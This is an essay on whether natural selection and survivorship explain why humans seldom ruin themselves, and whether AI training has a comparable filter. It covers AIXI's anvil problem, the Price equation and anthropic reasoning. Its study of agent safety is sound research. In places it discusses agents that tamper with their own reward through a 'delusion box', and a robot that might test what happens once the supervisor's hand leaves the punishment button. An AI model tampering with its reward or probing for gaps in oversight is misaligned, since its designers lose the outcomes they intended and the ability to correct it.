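# Natural selection, survivorship and why humans seldom ruin themselves: does AI training contain a comparable filter?

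## The argument from human survival and the reply from selection

Any agent that is part of the world it acts on can also act on itself and cause itself harm. People can wound their bodies, overwhelm their motivation with drugs or end their own lives, and a robot could crush the computer that runs it. Most people never ruin themselves in any of these ways, even though they know little about how a brain produces a mind. Researchers who study idealised models of artificial intelligence disagree about what follows from that. Marcus Hutter, who devised the best known of these models, finds the human record reassuring. He argues that people did well enough with a mistaken picture of themselves, so a machine with the same mistaken picture may do well enough too. The reply from selection is that people are a poor sample, because they descend from ancestors who lived long enough to have children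 and may have inherited whatever kept those ancestors from ruining themselves. A new machine has no such ancestry. This reply depends on claims about evolution and about AI training, and either set could be false.

### Agents inside and outside their world

Much of the dispute depends on whether an agent is outside its world or part of it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and nothing in the game can reach his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material as everything around her. She is too small to hold an accurate, detailed model of the whole world, and she can alter herself, for better or worse.

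Emmy is an *embedded agent*, a physical part of the world it acts on, so its actions can change or destroy the agent itself. Alexei is a *Cartesian agent* in relation to the game, which means that the theorist's model places him outside the game world and lets him exchange only actions and observations with it. (The name comes from René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances.) Every real person and machine is an embedded agent, but the standard theories of rational choice mostly describe Cartesian ones.

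AIXI, an idealised learner that Hutter proposed in 2000, is a mathematical version of Alexei. At each step it considers every program that could have generated its observations and rewards so far, giving shorter programs more weight. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so researchers use it as a standard to compare real systems against.

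All of those programs take actions as input and return observations and rewards. A program can describe a room, a robot and the computer inside the robot down to the last transistor, but the actions still come from outside the program. AIXI therefore cannot represent the possibility that its choices are made in that computer and would stop, or go wrong, if something broke it. AIXI is also harder to compute than any of the programs, which a computer can run or at least approximate, so no world that contains AIXI is among the worlds it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) covers the social case, in which an AIXI agent that meets a second AIXI agent faces an environment outside its own list of hypotheses.

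The resulting worry is that a Cartesian agent would destroy its own hardware because it cannot represent that its thinking depends on that hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and long-standing critic of AIXI, named this the *anvil problem*. In the usual story, a robot running AIXI drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Some program on its list predicts a large reward after the anvil falls, the robot has never tested that prediction, and nothing in its calculation represents the robot's own destruction.

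Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, used a mock dialogue between a critic and a defender of the model to consider whether AIXI could include death among its hypotheses. Suppose some programs end in a special signal for death. A program that reproduces everything so far and then prints that signal for ever will always be longer than at least one program that reproduces everything so far and carries on as before. Longer programs get less weight, and a robot that has never died has no evidence to make up the difference. A commenter objected that AIXI already allows for an ending, since some programs loop for ever without producing further output. The commenter was right about the mathematics. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the probabilities in models of this type can add up to less than one, and that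 the missing part covers the chance that the interaction stops.

That is of limited help, because by the usual convention everything after the stop counts as a reward of zero, and whether zero is bad depends on the scale. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent expects an average of 0.5 over its remaining 1,000 steps. If it stops now, it loses an expected total reward of 500. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the scale runs from −1 to 0 and the same future is worth −500, so stopping is the best option. Such a shift normally does not change what an agent should do, but here it turns an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. Experience does not correct the problem either. The longer AIXI survives, the closer its estimate of the chance of dying on its present course falls to zero, however dangerous its surroundings are.

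None of this proves that AIXI would drop the anvil. The critics' case is that nothing in its definition rules it out.

### Hutter's appeal to the human record

Hutter accepts that AIXI is a Cartesian dualist. He and Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, call it one in the opening sentence of their paper. But he disputes that this matters in practice. In Wyeth's account of their conversations, on which Hutter gave early feedback, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would leave the anvil alone, because humans long believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine.

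A comment under *The Problem with AIXI*, from someone who had discussed the problem with Hutter, describes how an agent could learn about its own hardware. An agent with a camera could build a model of its hardware by watching itself act, much as a person sees their hand and pen while writing. The commenter allows that the part that produces and stores the agent's choices may be an exception. That exception is a problem for the argument, because the anvil would land on that part.

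Wyeth did not accept Hutter's view at first, and the two eventually traced their disagreement to a gap in the definition. AIXI's formula specifies what it does after a history of its own choices, but not after a history containing actions it would never have chosen, for instance because an engineer with an electrode made the robot's arm jerk. The simplest way of filling the gap has AIXI carry on as though someone else had been choosing its actions for a while, and draw no conclusion about its own brain. Wyeth instead proposed that AIXI recompute what it would have chosen at every past step and compare this with what its camera shows the body did. AIXI would then have to explain any mismatch, and could learn that certain kinds of interference change what the body does. If a little interference spoils a few actions, it could infer that an anvil would probably spoil all of them permanently.

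Wyeth proved part of this. If a computable rule describes the interference, the modified AIXI earns as much reward as ordinary AIXI would in a world whose laws included the same interference. Wyeth argues only informally that the machine would therefore avoid dropping an anvil on itself, and the argument requires engineers to expose it to mild, reversible tampering before giving it powerful limbs. He compares the engineers to parents, which suggests that humans, too, stay safe partly because others protect them while they learn.

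In their 2025 paper, Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", which treats its own actions as part of the data to explain, the most direct way of putting AIXI inside its world. They proved that joint AIXI can fail to learn even a trivial environment, in which each reward copies the action just taken, if an adversary picks the actions. A version with its probabilities rescaled to add up to one learns any deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. But an agent that picks its own actions may never produce the adversary's sequence, so it remains unknown whether joint AIXI would behave sensibly in ordinary surroundings. Wyeth and Hutter view "reflective" AIXI more favorably because its hypotheses can include agents like itself, though that model still assumes unlimited computing power.

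Several of the readers who answered Wyeth's account disputed its comparison with humans rather than its mathematics. One wrote that whatever people believed about their souls, damaging their bodies hurt, so they had a strong instinct against it, and asked what AIXI has instead. The same reader suspected that belief in souls had in fact been dangerous, and that early Christianity had to declare suicide a sin because death soon after baptism looked like a sure way into heaven. Another pointed out that people who feel no pain do injure, blind and kill themselves. If these readers are right, the human record provides evidence about how dualists fare when pain and prohibitions also protect them, but very little about how they would fare on reasoning alone.

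Wyeth replied that a designer can supply the alarm by having sensors lower the reward whenever the robot's body is at risk. The machine will learn to avoid that signal long before it has any model of what the signal means. Bensinger had already objected that punishing a robot for approaching a cliff teaches it to expect small, passing punishments near cliffs. That leaves open the possibility of a large reward at the bottom, so an agent that values information has a reason to jump and find out. The robot may also notice that punishment comes when a human hand is near the button, which gives it a reason to test what happens once the hand is gone. The defender of AIXI in the dialogue has a fair answer to some of this. AIXI generalises extremely well, so after eight deadly things have hurt on approach, it will expect the ninth to hurt too. But this only teaches it to predict pain, because it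 still has no example of death to generalise from.

Bensinger argued that there ought to be a better design than AIXI, because humans don't drop anvils on their own heads. A commenter called Cyan replied that Cyan's own children would have been maimed or killed by that kind of mistake long ago if their parents had not taken precautions and watched them. Bensinger agreed, conceding that humans owe some of their safety to other humans, and fell back on the claim that the right architecture may be necessary but not sufficient for safe self-modification.

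Another critic of Bensinger's in the same debate thought the Cartesian question was a distraction. On this view, the anvil problem faces anything that learns by trial and error in a world where some mistakes are final, whether or not the learner can represent itself. Such a learner needs knowledge that its own trials did not supply. People know without trying it that cutting off a finger would be bad. The critic took this knowledge to be innate and said that an AI system left to act alone would need something equivalent. If the knowledge is innate, its origin needs explaining, and the selection argument offers an explanation.

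### Three ways of ruining oneself

The anvil is one case of *self-modification*, in which an agent changes its own body or hardware, reward signal, goals or way of learning. Three kinds of self-modification can be ruinous, and we have no reason to assume that humans are equally good at avoiding all three.

Damage to an agent's own body or hardware is the simplest case. A person might walk on an injured foot until the wound turns septic, or a robot might drop an anvil on the computer that runs it. The agent is worse off by its own standards, because it is now less able to get whatever it was trying to get.

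*Reward tampering*, or wireheading, means acting directly on one's own reward signal instead of achieving what the signal was meant to track. A heroin user gets pleasure without the food, company or success that ordinarily comes with it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined agents modelled on AIXI that could use a "delusion box" to rewrite their own inputs. They compared four kinds of agent and concluded that all but the knowledge-seeking agent would use the box constantly. An agent whose sole aim is a high reward signal makes no mistake by using the box, but its designers lose out because they wanted something done in the world. The heroin user's case is less clear-cut, since many addicts wish they did not want the drug.

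Harmful changes to one's own goals or way of learning are harder to notice. Someone who joins a sect that forbids doubt changes how they will weigh later evidence, including evidence about the sect. A comparable case in AI would be a general-purpose system with the task of winning chess matches and too little computing power, which rewrites itself as a pure chess program and can no longer reconsider that decision or anything else. Demski and Garrabrant worry about this kind of change in Emmy's case, and ask how she can be sure she isn't altering her original goals for the worse as she finds more and more ways to improve herself.

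### The selection argument in numbered premises

The selection argument grants Hutter's observation about people and denies that it carries over to machines.

1. Humans can alter themselves, yet they rarely ruin themselves.
2. They manage this without a correct theory of themselves as physical things.
3. What protects them is a set of inherited dispositions, which are still around because lineages without them died out.
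4. AI training has no process that leaves such dispositions.

*Conclusion:* human success is no ground for expecting trained AI systems to cope.

Premise 3 concerns *protective dispositions*, which steer an agent away from harming itself whether or not it understands why. Evolution produces them by inheritance. Premise 4 denies that training could produce them in some other way, but it might. Premise 3 also conflates selection with survivorship. *Selection* is a change in how common a trait is because its bearers leave more or fewer copies. *Survivorship* is the fact that only what lasted can be observed, which can make lasting look easier than it was. Selection would explain why people have protective dispositions, while survivorship would explain why Hutter finds so many dualists in good health.

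The conclusion removes a reason for confidence but does not predict disaster, since an AI system might still cope well for reasons that have nothing to do with humans. Hutter can accept premises 1 and 2, because his own argument depends on them. But he also needs the machine to share whatever protected people, and premises 3 and 4 dispute that. Premise 4 is the obvious one to challenge, because reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour more likely when a high numerical reward follows it, might weed out self-destructive behaviour in its own way.

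Decent evidence supports Premise 2. According to Pew Research Center's *Religious and spiritual beliefs* (2025), 86% of US adults believe that humans have a soul or spirit in addition to a physical body. Similar beliefs are common in other countries. In a Pew survey of 50,000 people in 36 countries, the median share believing in life after death was 64%, according to Religion News Service's *Beliefs in spirits, afterlife are popular across religiously diverse countries*.

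People who reject souls may still think of the mind as separate from the body. *Are You a Closet Dualist?* (Berent and Sansiveri, 2025) reports five experiments in which participants quickly sorted words under paired headings. In the first, with 32 undergraduates, people recognised body words such as "hand" faster and more accurately when the heading "body" appeared with "object" than when it appeared with "stuff". The pairing made no difference for mind words such as "belief". Later experiments used "solid" and "airy", and "airy" sped up responses to mind words. The pattern held even for participants who explicitly rejected dualism. The experiments measured associations between words, though, and do not show that anyone acts on those associations when crossing a road.

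Premise 2 still has a difficulty, because a person can be wrong about souls and right about nearly everything practical. Bensinger observed that humans form roughly accurate models of what drugs, food and injuries will do to their minds, and mostly act on them. They also watch other people die or suffer brain damage and conclude that the same could happen to them. AIXI cannot make that inference because it has no way of counting itself among the things it observes. Another commenter under his dialogue said that AIXI's structure prevents it from dropping its Cartesian view, whereas humans may be able to drop theirs. So premise 2 should claim only that people lack a correct *general* theory of themselves. That is enough for the selection argument, but it weakens Hutter's, since a false belief that people can work around with practical knowledge is a much milder handicap than being unable to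 consider a hypothesis at all. This difference between people and AIXI would remain even if evolution had nothing to do with human safety.

Premise 1 could have explanations other than premise 3. People may be safe mostly because they have little access to their own brains, which one commenter under *The Problem with AIXI* thought was probably a useful feature. They may learn caution in childhood. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* offers a reason to think they must learn at least some of it, which is that genes cannot directly specify circuitry that detects thoughts of death and makes a person afraid. Or other people may correct them, as Cyan did.

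These explanations can all be partly true, since a child learns from burns only if burns hurt, and the capacity for pain is plausibly inherited. But they have quite different implications for machines. If people are protected by poor access to their own brains, an AI agent with permission to edit its own code lacks that protection. If people learn caution, a machine might learn it too, provided its early mistakes are survivable. If other people keep them safe, it is more important to examine how an AI system is supervised than what its training has instilled in it.

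## What natural selection can and cannot explain

Premise 3 of the selection argument is that people have protective dispositions because lineages without them died out. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave an explanation of this form in his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969), which asks why people's expectations about nature so often turn out right. Induction, the habit of expecting new cases to resemble old ones, depends on a sense of which things are alike, and that sense could easily have failed to match the world. Quine explained the match by natural selection. According to the quotations site Quotewise, he wrote that creatures that keep getting their inductions wrong have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind".

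Quine did not think that selection had supplied all human knowledge. Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces a passage in which he calls the sense of similarity an animal endowment, which presumably evolved because it allows reasonable success in simple predictions. This sense changes as a person grows up, and science eventually develops its own standards of similarity. On this account, we should expect people to be right about fire, cliffs and rotten meat, but we have no reason to expect them to be right about the soul unless people with mistaken beliefs about it had fewer surviving children. So premise 2, that people lack a correct general theory of themselves, is consistent with premise 3.

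Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, made a parallel claim about scientific theories in 1980. He argued that the theories still in use make good predictions because scientists discard those that make bad ones. Many philosophers held that only the approximate truth of scientific theories could explain why science succeeds. Van Fraassen compared this to St Augustine's explanation that a mouse runs from a cat because it perceives the cat as its enemy. A Darwinian can explain the mouse's behaviour without assuming that its thoughts match the facts, because animals that failed to cope with their enemies are no longer around.

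Critics replied that this explains less than it seems to. Peter Lipton compared it to a club that admits only people with red hair. The admission rule explains why all the members have red hair, but not why any particular member does. Lipton also objected that past selection gives no reason to expect a successful theory to keep succeeding. The same applies to human safety, since an inherited fear of heights helps people survive only while falls are a likely cause of death.

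### Sober's classroom and Neander's reply

Philosophers of biology have argued about whether a filter can explain the traits of the individuals who pass it. In 1984 Elliott Sober described a classroom that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The entrance test explains why everyone in the room can read that well, but not why a particular child, Sam, can. To explain that, we would have to look at how Sam learned. Sober thought natural selection works like the entrance test. It can explain why a population consists of animals with a certain trait rather than animals without it, but each animal has the trait because of the genes it inherited and how it developed.

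Karen Neander objected that the classroom analogy leaves out repeated selection. A single entrance test only sorts children who can already read from children who cannot. Natural selection acts over many generations, and each round changes the population in which the next mutation will occur. Suppose that a protective reflex needs two new genetic variants, and that each arises by mutation in one birth in 100,000. If neither has spread, about one newborn in 10 billion will have both by chance. If the first is useful on its own and selection has already spread it to everyone, one newborn in 100,000 will have both. Selection has then made the reflex 100,000 times more likely to appear, so Neander counts selection as part of the explanation of why anybody has it.

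According to Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, Sober's defenders hold that selection may explain how a trait originated and how common it is, but not why a particular individual has it. In Sober's 1995 version of the argument, an organism with a single parent has trait G, which selection favoured over an alternative, B. If selection had favoured B instead, the parent might have had no offspring, and the organism would never have existed. Or the parent might still have reproduced and passed on G. In neither case does that organism have B, so Sober concludes that selection cannot explain why it has G and not B.

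Birch thinks this test is too strict, and gives the example of a traveller stuck in London who wants to get to Paris. There are leaves on the line in London, and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Removing only one of these obstacles would not have got the traveller to Paris, so by Sober's test neither explains why the traveller is still in London. The test fails in biology too. Suppose a moth is dark because its parents carried the gene variant for dark colouring, and that moths with the pale variant die before they can breed. If the parents had carried the pale variant, the moth would not have been pale, because it would never have existed. By Sober's test the parents' genes would therefore be irrelevant to the moth's colour, which is absurd. Birch prefers the philosopher Michael Strevens's method of constructing the most plausible story in which the other outcome happens and asking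 which actual events would have to change. Past selection can be one of those events.

Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, argues that both sides must say what makes an organism in an imagined history the same individual as an actual one. If a runner says they might have finished a race with more training, we can trace the imagined runner back to the real one. We cannot do this when the imagined history branches off generations before the organism exists. Sober's defenders have proposed the rule that the same individual must have the same parents, but according to Helgeson, nobody on the other side has offered a systematic alternative.

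The claim that selection made humans safe does not depend on settling this disagreement, because premise 3 is about a population, and both sides allow selection to explain why most people now alive have working protections. The disagreement matters more for machines. If Sober is right, an AI system that never went through natural selection may still have protective dispositions, just as a child who never took the entrance test may still be able to read because somebody taught them. To find out, we would have to look at how the system's developers made it. If Neander is right, the lack of such a history is a bigger problem. A complicated safeguard is very unlikely to arise by luck, so without many rounds of selection something else would have to build it.

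### The missing mechanism

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, object to explanations of this kind for a different reason. They had argued that researchers should study how people come to care about one another. A reader answered that people have empathy because evolution favoured it, and that an AI system will not face the same pressures. The reply was that this explains how the behaviour may have arisen but not how it works, and that a lack of evolutionary pressure does not rule it out in AI. One of the two called the appeal to selection pressure a "curiosity-stopper". On their account, evolution shaped a learning process, and that process produces each person's values from their experience. Engineers who understood the process might be able to copy it without repeating the evolution, much as the Wright brothers built an aeroplane without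 breeding birds.

The complaint resembles an older one in the philosophy of biology. Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, reports that various authors use "phylogeny fallacy" for the mistake of explaining an organism's present workings by its evolutionary history.

Premise 3 is open to this criticism because it leaves the protective dispositions unspecified. Selection could have favoured pain, a fear of heights or a talent for learning from small injuries, which protect against different dangers. Pain will make someone drop a hot pan, but it will not protect them from a painless poison. Until we know the mechanism, we cannot tell how far the protection extends, even in humans.

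Natural selection still helps explain why animals suit their surroundings. Birch points out that we could know everything about how a chameleon grows its sticky tongue and sharp claws, and still be amazed when it hatches, climbs a tree and catches an insect. The details of development do not explain why the animal fits its surroundings so well. Similarly, a complete account of how pain nerves grow would not explain why burns hurt and a good meal does not. Selection is a plausible explanation of that match, provided that there was enough variation and time.

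### The Price equation

George Price, an American population geneticist, published an equation in 1970 that splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect copying. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here θ (theta) is the value of a trait, such as how reckless an animal is. The bar means the average over the population and Δ means the change, so the left-hand side is the change in average recklessness from one generation to the next. The letter w stands for relative fitness, the number of offspring an animal leaves divided by the population's average number, so w averages 1. Cov(w, θ) is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is negative if reckless animals tend to leave fewer offspring, positive if they tend to leave more,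 and zero if there is no such tendency. In the last term, Δθ is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. E is the average of w Δθ over all parents, so those with more offspring count for more.

The equation follows from the definition of an average. Suppose type i makes up a share qᵢ of the population and has trait value θᵢ, and let a prime mark values in the next generation. The change in the average is Σq′ᵢθ′ᵢ − Σqᵢθᵢ, where Σ sums over all types. Adding and subtracting Σq′ᵢθᵢ turns this into Σ(q′ᵢ − qᵢ)θᵢ + Σq′ᵢ(θ′ᵢ − θᵢ). Each type's new share is its old share times its relative fitness (q′ᵢ = wᵢqᵢ), so the first sum equals the covariance and the second equals E(w Δθ).

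Suppose half the population is reckless (θ = 1) and half is careful (θ = 0), and the reckless leave 1% fewer offspring. Relative to the average, w is about 0.995 for the reckless and 1.005 for the careful, so the covariance is about −0.0025. If offspring always match their parents, the last term is zero and the reckless share falls from 50% to 49.75% in one generation. If instead one in 200 of the offspring of careful parents turns out reckless, the last term becomes +0.0025 and cancels the covariance. The population then stays half reckless indefinitely, even though the reckless leave fewer offspring in every generation.

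Frank stresses that the equation only describes change and assumes nothing about its causes, which is why he can also apply it to learning algorithms. It would still hold if lightning happened to strike more reckless people than careful ones. The equation therefore cannot show that selection made humans safe, but it helps identify what would have to be true if selection did.

### What selection needs

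Frank rewrites the covariance as the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. If either is zero, selection changes nothing. So if selection explains why humans seldom ruin themselves, their ancestors must have differed in how prone they were to harming themselves, and the more prone must have left fewer descendants. Children must also have resembled their parents, or imperfect copying would have undone the gains. *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory* sets out the same requirements for the biologist E. O. Wilson's suggestion that humans evolved to be xenophobic, aggressive and easy to indoctrinate. For xenophobia, the claim requires a past population in which people varied in the trait, the more xenophobic were fitter, and the trait was heritable.

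It is hard to check whether ancestral humans met these conditions for caution. Studying people today is not enough, because successful selection removes the variation it acts on. If everyone has inherited the same reflex, we can learn little about why it spread by comparing living people.

For natural selection to remove a harmful trait, the harm must also reduce reproduction on balance. The gene variants behind red hair tend to cause fair skin, which raises the risk of skin cancer but makes more vitamin D from weak sunlight. They could spread where the sun was weak because the benefit there outweighed the danger. A taste for risk could persist in the same way if it won survivors food or mates.

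A hazard must also recur over many generations, because selection can act only once on a single disaster. The hazard can take different forms, as long as the same inherited disposition helps each time.

Customs might evolve, as genes do, and a taboo on suicide could be an example. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on markets, learning and evolution, gives reasons to doubt that selection between whole cultures is strong enough to produce many such customs. The essay compares cultures to companies, which vary and go bankrupt but cannot copy themselves faithfully, so the good ones do not take over. Cultures rarely die out, and their customs change quickly in the meantime. The essay suggests that useful customs are more likely to develop in areas such as farming, where people get regular feedback on results that matter to them. If that is right, useful rules about self-harm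 are more likely to come from people noticing what went wrong than from the extinction of cultures with worse rules.

### How fast selection works

Even when all the conditions hold, selection can be slow. If the reckless and careful types again breed true and start in equal numbers, and the reckless have a 1% disadvantage, the ratio of reckless to careful falls by 1% each generation. After n generations it is 0.99ⁿ. After 100 generations the ratio is 0.366, and the reckless still make up about 27% of the population. They fall to 1% of the population when the ratio reaches 1 to 99, which takes ln 99 ÷ −ln 0.99, or about 457 generations.

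The time depends heavily on the size of the disadvantage:

| Disadvantage per generation | Generations to fall from 50% to 1% | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 1,100 |
| 1% | 457 | 11,400 |
| 0.1% | 4,593 | 115,000 |
| 0.005% | 91,900 | 2.3 million |

Natural selection would have had ample time to act on many bodily dangers, even where the fitness disadvantage was only 0.1%, because animals were falling, bleeding and eating poisonous food long before humans existed. But it could not have done much about a weakness that first became harmful in Roman times, unless the harm was severe.

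### Why harmful variants persist

The two types in that example breed true, but real genes mutate, so new copies of a harmful variant keep appearing. The variant's frequency settles where mutation adds copies as fast as selection removes them. Geneticists call this *mutation-selection balance*. At this point, the two terms on the right of the Price equation cancel.

People carry two copies of most genes. Let μ (mu) be the chance that a normal copy of a gene mutates into a harmful variant in a generation, s the reproductive disadvantage of people harmed by the variant, and q the variant's share of all copies of the gene. While the variant is rare, mutation raises q by about μ per generation.

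If the variant is dominant, a single copy causes harm, so almost every copy is exposed to selection, which lowers the variant's frequency, q, by about sq. Mutation and selection balance when μ = sq, so q = μ/s. With a mutation rate (μ) of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% disadvantage (s), q is 1 in 10,000.

A recessive variant harms only people with two copies, who make up q² of the population if people mate at random. Selection then lowers q by only about sq² each generation, and mutation balances selection at q = √(μ/s). With the same mutation rate and disadvantage, q is 1 in 100. Most copies are in people who also have one normal copy, where selection cannot act on them. Even if two copies always killed a child, the variant would persist at about 1 in 316.

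These figures are shares of gene copies, and the two variants differ less in how many people they harm. About one person in 5,000 has the dominant variant, while one in 10,000 has two copies of the recessive variant. About one in 50 carries a single recessive copy, which is harmless.

The numbers are small for any one gene, but a behaviour can depend on many genes. Suppose 500 different genes could each mutate into a dominant variant that makes people prone to harm themselves, with the same mutation rate and disadvantage as before. About one person in ten would carry at least one of these variants. The figure of 500 is only illustrative, but the example shows why some self-destructive behaviour is compatible with premise 3. It also shows why the premise is harder to test: without estimates of the mutation rates and of how much the variants reduce reproduction, someone could reconcile it with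 almost any rate of self-ruin.

### New, rare and late harms

Natural selection had the best chance of reducing inherited tendencies towards harms that are old and common and that strike before people have finished having children, such as walking on a broken leg or leaving a hand in a fire. It could have reduced these tendencies to the low level that mutation maintains.

Natural selection has had little time to act on new hazards. Heroin went on sale in 1898, about five generations ago. If half the population had inherited a weakness for it, and that weakness had reduced their number of offspring by 10% in every generation since, 37% of the population would still have it. Older protections can sometimes work against a new danger, but only if the danger triggers them. Pain makes someone pull their hand off an electric hob, but a lethal dose of radiation may not hurt at all while a person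 is receiving it.

A rare hazard may do too little damage for selection to act on. Suppose that one person in 10,000 meets a certain danger before having children, and that an inherited disposition makes it fatal half the time. The disposition would lower its carriers' average chance of surviving to have children by 0.005%, and selection would take 2.3 million years to reduce its frequency from 50% to 1%. In a population of about 10,000 breeding adults, random differences in who has children would affect that frequency as much as the hazard would.

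The age at which harm occurs can matter more than its severity. If a disposition kills people at an age by which they have had 99% of their children, it reduces their reproduction by only about 1%. If it kills them after their last child is born, it has no direct effect on their reproduction, though it may still reduce how many of their descendants survive if parents and grandparents help the young.

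Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for damage to the body, and much less plausible for the other two kinds of self-modification. The most direct ways of tampering with one's own reward are recent. No human ancestor could rewrite the rules by which their own brain learned, so selection could not have prepared people to do so safely. People can change their goals more slowly, for instance by joining a sect that forbids doubt, but that need not leave them with fewer descendants. If members of the sect have large families, selection could even favour the disposition to join.

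## What our own survival can and cannot show

None of our ancestors ruined themselves before having children, but the danger may still have been large and our ancestors lucky. If other lines of creatures with the same powers over themselves died out, they left no descendants who could conclude that the danger was great.

Selection changes what exists, whereas survivorship biases what we see. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Teruji Thomas, 2024) gives the example of David, who seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence for the diet, since David would probably have found ten such centenarians even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence. The ten lives could be identical in both cases, so the difference in evidence comes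 from how David chose them.

### Shulman and Bostrom on the evolution of intelligence

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that engineers could probably build human-level AI before long, because blind evolution had already produced human intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a gap in this argument. Every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that evolution produced human-level intelligence, whether this happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. This is an *observation selection effect*, which arises when the existence of an observer guarantees a piece of evidence.

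Asking whether learners survive their own power to alter themselves extends Shulman and Bostrom's reasoning to a question they did not discuss. Suppose that many lineages of such learners have arisen, on Earth or elsewhere. Whether most of them lasted or nearly all destroyed themselves, anyone able to ask belongs to a lineage that lasted.

How much we can learn from our own existence depends on which of two rules we use. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, observers should reason as if they were drawn at random from their reference class, which might be all humans or all intelligent beings. Under the *self-indication assumption*, they should also treat their existence as evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist.

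Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if it lands tails, 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One of these people who follows only the self-sampling assumption will at first consider heads and tails equally likely. If they then learn that their room is one of the first ten, they should favour heads by 100 to 1, because everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. Someone who also accepts the self-indication assumption starts out favouring tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning that their room is one of the first ten then brings them back to even odds.

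### A worked example

Suppose self-modification is either mild or dangerous, and we consider the two equally likely before taking our own survival into account. A lineage of learners able to alter themselves survives with probability 0.9 if self-modification is mild and 0.001 if it is dangerous.

If ours is the only such lineage that has ever existed, its survival is 900 times as likely under the mild hypothesis as under the dangerous one (0.9 ÷ 0.001). The probability that self-modification is dangerous therefore falls from 50% to 1 in 901, about 0.1%.

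Suppose there have been a million lineages, and that observers arise only in those that survive. We would expect 900,000 survivors on the mild hypothesis and 1,000 on the dangerous one. Even on the dangerous hypothesis, the chance that no lineage survives is 0.999 to the millionth power, which is less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴. So on either hypothesis, there will almost certainly be observers who find that their own lineage survived. Under self-sampling, our survival is therefore almost no evidence either way. Under self-indication, the odds return to 900 to 1 in favour of the mild hypothesis, because it produces 900 times as many observers (if surviving lineages are equally populous).

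The strength of the evidence under self-sampling falls steadily as the number of lineages rises:

| Lineages tried | Chance that at least one survives if self-modification is dangerous | Odds favouring "mild" under self-sampling | Odds favouring "mild" under self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 900 to 1 | 900 to 1 |
| 10 | 1% | 100 to 1 | 900 to 1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.5 to 1 | 900 to 1 |
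| 1,000 | 63% | 1.6 to 1 | 900 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 1 to 1 | 900 to 1 |

Nobody knows which row describes our situation. The self-sampling column also depends on the reference class. Suppose each doomed lineage had, before it ended, as many members who count as observers as each surviving lineage had. A randomly chosen observer would then belong to a surviving lineage 90% of the time on the mild hypothesis and 0.1% of the time on the dangerous one, so self-sampling would also give 900 to 1.

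Self-indication seems to support Hutter, but it has awkward consequences. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone who accepts it should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. Anyone who accepts it and gives even the slightest probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must also become certain that we live in such a world.

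Self-indication also gives little reassurance about the future. It favours hypotheses on which many lineages get as far as ours has, whatever happens to them next. Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, and self-indication initially favours explanations in which the obstacle comes after intelligence evolves. One such explanation is that civilisations almost always destroy themselves before they colonise space. By the same reasoning, self-modification may have been safe enough for our ancestors but still be ruinous with better tools.

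So far the example has assumed that every lineage faces the same danger. Suppose instead that half of the million lineages have good protective dispositions and survive with probability 0.9, while the other half have none and survive with probability 0.001. About 450,000 protected lineages and 500 unprotected ones will survive. Under both rules, the odds that our own lineage is protected are now 900 to 1. But a new learner drawn at random from the two kinds would have only a 45% chance of surviving. In this case, as the selection argument holds, our survival would be strong evidence that we are protected but would tell us little about a machine built without our protections.

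### The anthropic shadow

No historical record that we can read contains a disaster that would have prevented our existence. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes us underestimate the chance of such disasters, and calls the histories we cannot observe the *anthropic shadow*. The paper applies the argument to the risk of human extinction. Milan Ćirković had first used it in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) to question whether Earth's history of mass extinctions is unusual.

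Their simplest model has a single possible catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. Let P be the chance that it happens in a given period and Q the chance that humans survive if it does. We could exist today either because there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or because there was one and our ancestors survived it, which has probability PQ. Given that we exist, the probability that an eruption happened is:

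PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

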